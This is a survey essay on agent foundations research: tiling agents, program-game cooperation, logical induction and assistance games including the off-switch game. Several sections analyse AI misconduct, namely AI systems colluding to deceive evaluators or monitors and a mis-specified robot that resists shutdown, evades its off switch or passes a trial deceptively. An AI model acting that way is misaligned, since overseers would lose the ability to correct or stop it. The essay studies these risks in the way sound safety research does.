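Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a repair called *parametric polymorphism*, in which the theory stays the same from one generation to the next. The theory includes an unspecified number $\kappa$ and the assumption that if $\kappa > 0$ and the theory proves a statement about $\kappa$, then the statement holds for $\kappa - 1$. The agent acts only if it can prove that the reactor will be safe for the next $\kappa$ steps.

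A successor that takes over one step later will also demand a proof of safety for $\kappa$ steps. The agent may conclude from that proof only that the reactor will be safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps after the handover. Adding the step before the handover gives the $\kappa$ steps the agent needs, so it can approve an exact copy. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the theory never implies that everything it proves is true at full strength. The drawback is that the designers have to write the goal in terms of $\kappa$, in a form that loses only one step at each handover, such as "stay safe for $\kappa$ steps", and many goals don't fit this pattern.

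An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose the agent wants someone to press a button eventually, and it can prove that its successor will make sure of that. It then has no reason to press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, so no agent ever presses the button. MIRI researchers called this the procrastination paradox.

"Vingean Reflection", Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's 2015 survey of the work, treated proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor, but conceded that real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone. Using proofs made the problem less realistic but let people state it exactly. A version for agents that weigh probabilities, as any real system must, remained an open problem.

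### Objections and replies at the time

Some machine learning researchers doubted that the obstacle mattered. One argument was that people predict their own behavior fairly well without proving anything, so an AI system could do the same. Another was that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no general method can settle such questions for every program.

MIRI's researchers had a good answer to the second argument. The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy, because the agent has to trust its own standard of proof, not because the program is too complicated to analyze.

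They answered the first argument by saying that ordinary judgment fails too often for a system that modifies itself many times. If a system makes a billion changes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the expected number of corruptions is about 1,000. For a 99 percent chance of none, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion. Proofs don't add a new risk at every step, because they are all correct if the axioms are true.

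That argument assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. It also assumes that the axioms describe the goal and the machine correctly, which is where a proof about a real system would be most likely to go wrong. The critics also had a practical alternative, in which an agent could restrict itself to changes that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and verify every transition between them. This avoids the obstacle as long as the agent checks the successor's behavior directly, but it doesn't help when the successor will go on to approve further changes by a standard that the agent has to trust.

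Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant, was skeptical of all of MIRI's work on *highly reliable agent design*, the attempt to describe in full how an ideal agent should reason and decide. In 2017 the head of its technical AI safety work estimated a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research. He lowered the figure to 10 percent after allowing for other approaches, such as training systems to reason in ways people approve of. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design or fix one. He also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm against the program, although he admitted that philosophers had neglected MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was good.

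Defenders replied that the aim was to remove confusion, not to specify a system. Nobody had a formal account of how an agent could conclude that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality, and proof-based agents were simple enough to show exactly where the attempt fails. This is a fair reason to study an unrealistic model, but it makes the program hard to judge, because only the people who were confused can say whether they are less confused, whereas engineers can test whether a design works.

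The obstacle also depended on modeling agents as reasoning by proof. In April 2013, several weeks before Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But he didn't show that probabilistic agents tile, and that question remained open after the work on proofs ended.

### From proof to trust

The original line of work was short-lived. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a partial list of posts on the subject, has two posts from 2013, one from 2014 and three from 2015, the last of which is a list of open problems published in July. The next two, from 2018, are attempts to replace proofs with probabilities. After that there is almost nothing until 2024, when Abram Demski, who had recently left MIRI, began looking for collaborators.

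*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust by what an agent would choose to do, rather than by what it can prove about its successor. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other when given the chance, and a property tiles if an agent's earlier versions trust its later ones. The definition also covers people, so whether a person can justifiably trust an AI system becomes a version of the alignment problem. Whether an AI system would leave people free to change it is a question about *corrigibility*.

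Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned which situation it was in. Tiling is almost trivial for one version, which chooses a complete policy in advance. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it. If only outward behavior affects the outcome, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later one.

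A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, which can create coordination problems. In the paper's example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told it is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of pressing red in the other round, green is worth $2 on average and red is worth $4. It therefore presses red and misses the $10, which would give it good reason to rewrite itself.

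The main theorem therefore assumes that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and can't trigger further modifications. The proof then compares forcing a particular response on the agent's later self with leaving the later self to choose. Since the agent expects its later self to choose the best response, forcing one can't do better.

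This meets the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will choose, though it does need to know how good that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding the move, and they admit that this requirement nearly violates the principle. They call their results mathematical sketches that are far from practical advice.

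Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by up to $\varepsilon$, and shows that self-modification can then look better by at most $\varepsilon$. This apparent advantage disappears only if the error shrinks to zero uniformly across all possible modifications as the agent learns. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from early 2026, a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions and lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He considers it an incremental improvement.

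In the 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, Demski returns to the decision theory behind the next theorem. He argues that updateless agents do better across a wider range of problems, but concedes that they need a *prior*, a set of starting beliefs by which to judge every commitment. That is a lot to require when a person and an AI system describe the world in different concepts, which is the case that matters most for trust between them. In his current project, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training program MATS, he studies that relationship using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. He has one reasoner that uses this method represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another represent AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other.

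### Programs that prove things about each other

Löb's theorem has been more productive in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point instead of 2.

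In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games, and one of his programs cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, the programs cooperate and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But it defects against an equivalent program with one extra space in its code.

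FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. Six researchers, including Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Fallenstein, analyzed it in the early years of tiling research. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. To see why, let $\varphi$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves $\varphi$, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes $\varphi$ true. This follows in PA from the programs' code, so PA proves $\square\varphi \to \varphi$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $\varphi$.

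The implication that made the tiling agent's theory useless is harmless here because it covers only one sentence, and the programs are written so that proving that sentence makes it true. As long as PA proves only truths about the programs, FairBot also cannot be exploited, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

FairBot's proof search might run forever, so Andrew Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of at most $k$ symbols. He proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, under which two copies of this version cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Nobody has worked out how large $k$ must be in a standard proof system, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Until it is solved, we can't tell from the theorem whether two programs could find their proof in an hour or would need longer than the age of the universe.

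*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) fixes a specific proof system and verifies its results in the proof checker Lean, including theorems showing that bounded programs cooperate with themselves. Some of the theorems are conditional on unresolved questions about proof length. The paper also refutes an example in an earlier paper by Critch and others and settles several problems that paper had left open.

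One of those problems sets DupocBot, the bounded FairBot, against its mirror image. DupocBot defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The solution uses the symmetry between them:

1. In this proof system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. The exchange turns the statement DupocBot is looking for into the one CupodBot is looking for, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
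3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements.
4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

CupodBot gets the worst possible payoff, no matter how large $k$ is. This result depends on the proof system treating the two actions symmetrically. The team ensured this by not specifying which action is encoded as 0 and which as 1.

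### When cooperation is the danger

Early work on program games treated cooperation as the goal, but Duclaux and colleagues consider cases where it is harmful. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehavior and both would rather stay silent, cooperating means colluding against their human overseers. Debate would also fail if the two debaters colluded. The paper cites 2026 reports of AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, including some that ended their own runs to get information for others.

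Real AI systems rarely have access to each other's full code or weights, so the paper gives each program only a probability for each program its opponent might be. A modified DupocBot cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative have a combined probability above some threshold. For example, if the threshold is 60 percent and it assigns 70 percent to a cooperator and 30 percent to a defector, it cooperates. If the opponent is in fact the defector, the modified DupocBot loses, which can't happen to the original.

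One theorem shows that such partial information makes no difference if each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers. The equilibria in which players don't randomize then have the same outcomes as if the players had no information about each other's programs, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if two systems know each other only by their behavior on tests, and can tell tests from real use, neither can make its cooperation depend on what the other will do in real use.

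In the paper's simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. This suggests developers could reduce collusion by limiting what AI systems know about each other. But the paper leaves open whether more transparency always has this effect, and systems that interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation without reading each other's code. The simulated programs also follow fixed rules, whereas language models don't decide by searching for proofs.

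### The five tests

Judged by its original aim, the work on tiling agents barely passes the test of new results by others. Researchers at or close to MIRI produced most of the early work, and Demski's theorems address the same question without the original logic. Developers don't use the formalism. They decide whether to deploy a new model by testing it, not by requiring a proof from its predecessor. No experiment has confirmed or corrected the theory, and no leading AI system fits its central assumption that an agent acts only on proofs. The mathematics of descending theories and $\kappa$ has largely dropped out of use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff stated the problem precisely and found ways around the obstacle for agents that rely on logic, but they acknowledged that this only partly solved the problem of self-modification. The later theorems for probabilistic agents still rest on assumptions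 that no real system is known to meet.

Program games clearly pass the first test. The 2026 paper comes mainly from researchers in Zürich, and other groups study programs that simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. They fail the test of use by developers, and experiments so far involve only simple programs. The mathematics has lasted very well. The 2026 paper uses the same kind of program and the same theorem as the original work on FairBot, and a computer has now checked the arguments. The original work aimed for cooperation that doesn't require identical code and can't be exploited. FairBot achieves this with unlimited time to search for proofs, and the bounded version achieves it for some sufficiently large but still unknown $k$.

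## Logical induction

The agents in the tiling work act only on what they can prove, but people hold opinions about mathematical statements that nobody has proved. Many mathematicians think the twin prime conjecture is true, and a new bound on the gaps between primes can reasonably make them a little surer of it. *Logical uncertainty* is the problem of how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written by five researchers at MIRI, proposed a criterion for doing this well and an algorithm that meets it.

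Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about mathematical facts that haven't been computed, because it requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The rule therefore requires a reasoner to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which no one is before computing it.

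The hard part of assigning probabilities to logical statements is making them sensible before proofs are found. Getting them right eventually is easy, because a program could give every statement a probability of 0, search through all possible proofs, and change a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. But the program's probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved would not be useful.

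### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and his coauthors treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a slow *deductive process* lists theorems, for example all those with proofs of at most $n$ characters by day $n$.

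A trader is a rule that reads the prices up to and including day $n$ and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Let $T_i(\varphi)$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ it buys on day $i$, at price $P_i(\varphi)$. Its net worth on day $n$ is

$$\sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\bigr),$$

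where $W$ is a "world", which gives every sentence the value 1 or 0. The definition considers every world that fits the theorems listed so far, checking only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all such worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

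Valuing shares by worlds matters because some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. If the deductive process then lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if neither sentence is ever proved. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out, a market that paid out only for proofs would price the probability that a sentence is provable, not the probability that it is true.

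The logical induction criterion weakens a standard from a classic argument for the laws of probability. In that argument, a bookmaker can sell anyone whose beliefs violate those laws a set of bets that is certain to lose the buyer money. Ruling out every such set of bets is too strict a standard for beliefs about mathematics, since a bookmaker needs only one mathematical fact that the buyer doesn't know. Logical induction therefore considers only betting strategies that an efficient algorithm can find.

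### A trader who bets on digits of pi

Let sentence $n$ be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit is so far out that nobody can compute it by day $n$. Suppose a tenth of these sentences are true, and no efficient rule can pick out a group in which 7s are more or less common. If the market keeps pricing the sentences at 8 cents, a trader can buy one share in each of 1,000 sentences for $80. About 100 of the shares will pay $1 each, for a profit of about $20, and the trader can repeat this forever.

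The trader has to limit its risk. If it bought a share every day while the digits took years to compute, there would always be a possible world in which all its unsettled shares were worthless, and its possible losses would grow without limit. It therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total, and waits for old bets to settle before buying more.

The trader also has to respond smoothly to prices. In this example it buys nothing at 9 cents or more, its full allowance at 8 cents or less, and a proportional amount in between. Once the frequency of 7s among its purchases has settled near a tenth, the proof guarantees a net worth of at least half a cent per share bought, minus $1. That minimum is $4 after 1,000 shares, and it grows as the trader buys more.

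If the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ were 8 cents or less infinitely often, this trader would exploit the market. A similar trader would profit by selling if the price were too high. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so a logical inductor's price must converge to 10 cents.

The smoothness rule prevents a paradox that arises with sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, no price would balance their orders. With smooth trading rules, traders shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so there is always a price at which they do neither.

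### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one large trader and then finds prices at which that trader makes almost nothing:

1. It lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. Each pair defines a trader, which makes no trade on days when the program fails to produce a valid strategy in time.
2. It gives each trader every possible whole-dollar budget and shrinks any trade that could lose more than the budget allows.
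3. It adds the trades together, with a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ for trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so each day's sum is finite.
4. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the combined trade gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Step 4 always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Since the trading rules are continuous, the theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

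The combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, and the weighted losses of its members come to at most $2, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ gains less than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. With a budget of $1, this limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars for the hundredth with the same budget, but the criterion requires only that each limit be finite.

### What a logical inductor learns

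Every price converges. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly buying one share at the low price and selling it at the high one. The limits of the prices form a consistent probability distribution, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

A logical inductor can learn to trust a pattern before its individual cases are proved. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Nobody can prove this in general, but anyone could prove it for a given input by running the program. As *n* grows, the inductor's price on day *n* for the *n*th such statement approaches $1, even if that run would take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

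A logical inductor is calibrated in the sense that about 80 percent of the sentences it prices near 80 cents are true, provided that this share converges. It may not converge if the sentences come in blocks of 10, then 100, then 1,000, with each block all true or all false. If nobody can predict the next block, 50 percent is the right probability for each sentence. Yet after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far would be true, and the 50 percent prices would look badly miscalibrated.

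**Trust in its own future beliefs.** Roughly, a logical inductor satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p.$$

If a logical inductor learned that it would later give a sentence a probability above 95 percent, it would give that sentence at least about 95 percent now. This partly answers the Löbian obstacle, because the inductor can trust its later self without assuming that everything it will believe is true. It also handles sentences about itself. For a series of sentences of the form "my price on day $n$ will be below 80 cents", the price on day $n$ converges to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will land on.

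The 2016 paper lists 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, which can't all hold at once. The algorithm was built to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient strategy can exploit it. Ten more follow from the criterion, which is the best evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning and isn't just a set of convenient assumptions.

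### Guarantees without a deadline

Garrabrant's team call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute force. For a trade that involves 30 sentences, it may have to check each candidate set of prices against about a billion combinations of true and false. A user also cannot direct its computation toward one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

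The deeper problem, which a faster computer wouldn't solve, is that no computable rule can determine how long to wait. Suppose a rule gave, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. An algorithm could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses one of these deadlines. One of the two must eventually happen, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays a fixed distance below $1 in the long run. But no algorithm can decide provability for a theory that includes arithmetic.

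Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A market could price every sentence at 50 cents for the first trillion days and still meet the criterion, so the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day.

### Where the idea went

Garrabrant and his coauthors restated the criterion in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer applied a related idea to decisions. Their *bounded rational inductive agents* keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choices yield high rewards, and follow those that achieve the rewards they predict. The 2024 betting paper restates Garrabrant's algorithm and calls his method the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

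Levine suggests using logical induction in program games. FairBot depends on finding a proof, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. A logical inductor could provide this by assigning a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates". Demski is also using logical induction in a current project on trust between people and AI systems.

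Philosophers working on almost the same question may not have noticed the logical induction result. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable function can give every sentence of arithmetic a probability and every theorem probability 1. With such a function, one could go through the sentences in order, keeping either each sentence or its negation so that the conjunction of everything kept still had positive probability. This would produce a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano Arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

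The paper shows that the best one can get is a function that a computer can approximate with guesses that eventually converge. A logical inductor's final prices are such a function. The paper ends by saying that it is still unclear how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. The daily prices of a logical inductor are a strong candidate, but the paper never mentions logical induction.

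Mercier and colleagues make a good case that a probability one can reach only in the limit is useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they know roughly how fast their estimates improve. Logical induction has no such rates, so the objection applies to it too.

### Estimates from arguments instead of track records

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has taken another approach to estimating what nobody has proved. Its *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and uses those arguments to estimate the expression's value. The estimator treats two parts of the expression as independent unless an argument shows a connection between them.

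*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the individual digits, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is the correct sum, 78. A logical inductor would instead learn the average from digits it had already seen, by finding that no efficient trader could profit from a different estimate.

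Christiano's team want an estimator that can't predict its own errors, and a logical inductor's current price likewise comes to match its expected future price. Despite this similarity, the team describe a 2022 paper by Christiano and others as, to their knowledge, the first in-depth attempt to formalize heuristic arguments. Christiano had commented on the 2016 work on logical induction, so he presumably thought it addressed a different question.

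The difference matters for neural networks, where Christiano and colleagues hope to apply their estimators. A logical inductor might assign a high probability to a network behaving well because it behaved well on thousands of earlier inputs, but the network could still act differently once deployed. An argument about how the network computes its outputs might reveal this danger without an example of it, although somebody would first have to find the argument.

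### Why the uptake has been small

The lack of finite-time guarantees is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the only one. Without them, an engineer can't use the theorems to predict what a system will do this year. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which Garrabrant and colleagues took as a model, is even less practical, because no computer can run it exactly. Yet its basic approach of consulting many predictors and favoring those that are accurate and simple is common in machine learning.

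Logical induction also has no established link to neural networks, whose training does not resemble a market of listed traders. The 2016 paper suggested connecting them by choosing a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, using gradient descent to find roughly stable prices, and testing whether the result learns to respect logical patterns. If this worked well, it would suggest that the lack of a link had been the main obstacle.

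A third explanation, that researchers didn't need to answer this question first, seems more convincing, at least for alignment. Language models can give rough probabilities for unproved conjectures, and nobody had to define ideal mathematical beliefs to train them. Those probabilities may be poor, but developers can measure and improve them without the theory. Much practical alignment work concerns what training rewards and whether models are honest, and a better account of logical uncertainty would help little with either. Such an account could matter more if AI systems had to decide whether to trust their successors' reasoning.

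The best defence of the work is that it cleared up a conceptual confusion. Before 2016, researchers had a long list of desirable properties but no agreement on what a solution would look like. Garrabrant's team showed that one condition implies many of these properties and that smooth trading rules avoid the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This defence is stronger than the similar one for tiling agents, because anyone can check the proofs. But the 2026 philosophy paper suggests that many people who would benefit from the result don't know about it.

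### The five tests

Logical induction passes the test of having led others to new results, though on a modest scale. The work on decisions and on betting extends its approach, but Demski, who co-wrote the work on decisions, had long been close to MIRI.

Logical induction fails the test of use by developers in its published form. The algorithm is far too slow, and "Logical Induction" says it was not intended for practical use. A practical variant might do better, but the theorems wouldn't automatically apply to it.

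Experiments can't confirm or correct the main theorems, because any finite record of prices is compatible with the criterion. They could test a practical variant, which the 2016 paper left as an open question.

The mathematics of logical induction has lasted well in the work that still uses it. The 2024 paper restates the original algorithm, and Levine's 2026 survey gives the same criterion, based on a polynomial-time trader with bounded risk. Heuristic estimators have a similar goal but are a separate line of work, so they aren't evidence that logical induction has lasted.

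Garrabrant and his coauthors delivered the partial solution to logical uncertainty that they promised. They also hoped it would be a first step towards models of agents that reason about themselves, which could help people build more reliable AI systems. Researchers have since developed the theory somewhat further, but it has not yet made a real system more reliable.

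## Assistance games and the power-seeking theorems

Tiling agents and logical induction came from mathematical logic and had little to do with how people build AI systems. Assistance games and the power-seeking theorems use the standard models of reinforcement learning, so machine learning researchers could read them without learning a new field. Yet developers adopted RLHF instead of assistance games, and the power-seeking theorems have mostly been used in arguments about risk.

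### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a game in which a human and a robot share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ from the set $\Theta$, which only the human sees. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

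Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behavior. A robot that copied the reward of someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

A version of the paper's office-supplies example shows how that assumption can lead to a worse outcome. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. If the person acted as if alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude only that $\theta$ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their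 items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that paperclips and staples are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's best policy therefore includes teaching the robot, even though the game doesn't reward teaching directly.

Solving such a game is a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot only has to remember the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$, not the whole history. That makes the problem much easier than most games with private information, but POMDPs are still hard to solve.

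### The off switch

The best-known result about these games concerns whether a robot would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, gives a robot three options. The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Deferring therefore gains the robot 4 more than acting at once, even though it was not instructed to value obedience.

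The gain comes from the human's knowledge. If the robot treated the switch as a random event, deferring would yield between 0 and 2, and the robot would do better to act. The next table shows that the gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Its last column assumes a human who makes the right choice 90 percent of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who is right 90% of the time |
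|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain about what the human wants gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to a fallible one. In this example, the robot should defer only while the human is more likely to be right than it is. The paper uses a more forgiving model, in which people seldom err when a lot is at stake, but reaches the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves under several models of human error that a robot facing a fallible human leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

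This isn't always a defect. In an example from Hadfield-Menell's team, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot being able to learn the action's value only from the human. If the robot could learn the value by itself, it could disable the switch, investigate and then decide. In the example, that would also yield 6, so the robot would have no reason to prefer human oversight.

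### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what it doesn't know. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that people need an off switch most when that assumption fails.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. The two possible preferences are equally likely. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it calculates that this action is better under both preferences. It will ignore a shutdown instruction for the same reason. It can update its beliefs about the human's preference, but it treats the formula that contains the error as certain.

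The faulty robot meets the dangerous preference 5 percent of the time and loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9 to the average, so no human strategy makes the robot worth switching on. If the robot is hard-coded to obey shutdown instructions, a person can average 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will, and the person faces the same losses as before.

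*The Off-Switch Game* left incorrect models to future work. The closest thing to a reply is a safeguard that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The robot follows orders for a trial period, checks whether its model predicted them, and follows orders permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey's counterexample is a robot that classes a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the trial, and from then on always does the bad one.

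Carey's objection refutes the claim that uncertainty about reward is enough to ensure that a system lets people switch it off, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Carey thinks assistance games could describe a better design, in which the robot has no incentive to remove a small, verified shutdown module. In that design, though, the safety would come from the module rather than from uncertainty about reward.

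### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, the games people studied had only around ten possible goals.

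*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1 point.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might gain by preventing the person from building.

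AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses the person's behavior to predict both the finished house and the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to evaluate possible actions. The table shows results with a simulated builder that imitates people.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house completed | Share built by the assistant |
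|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

People who built the same house with different assistants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, an expert human 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When a wall was too tall and the person broke one block, AssistanceZero removed the other excess blocks.

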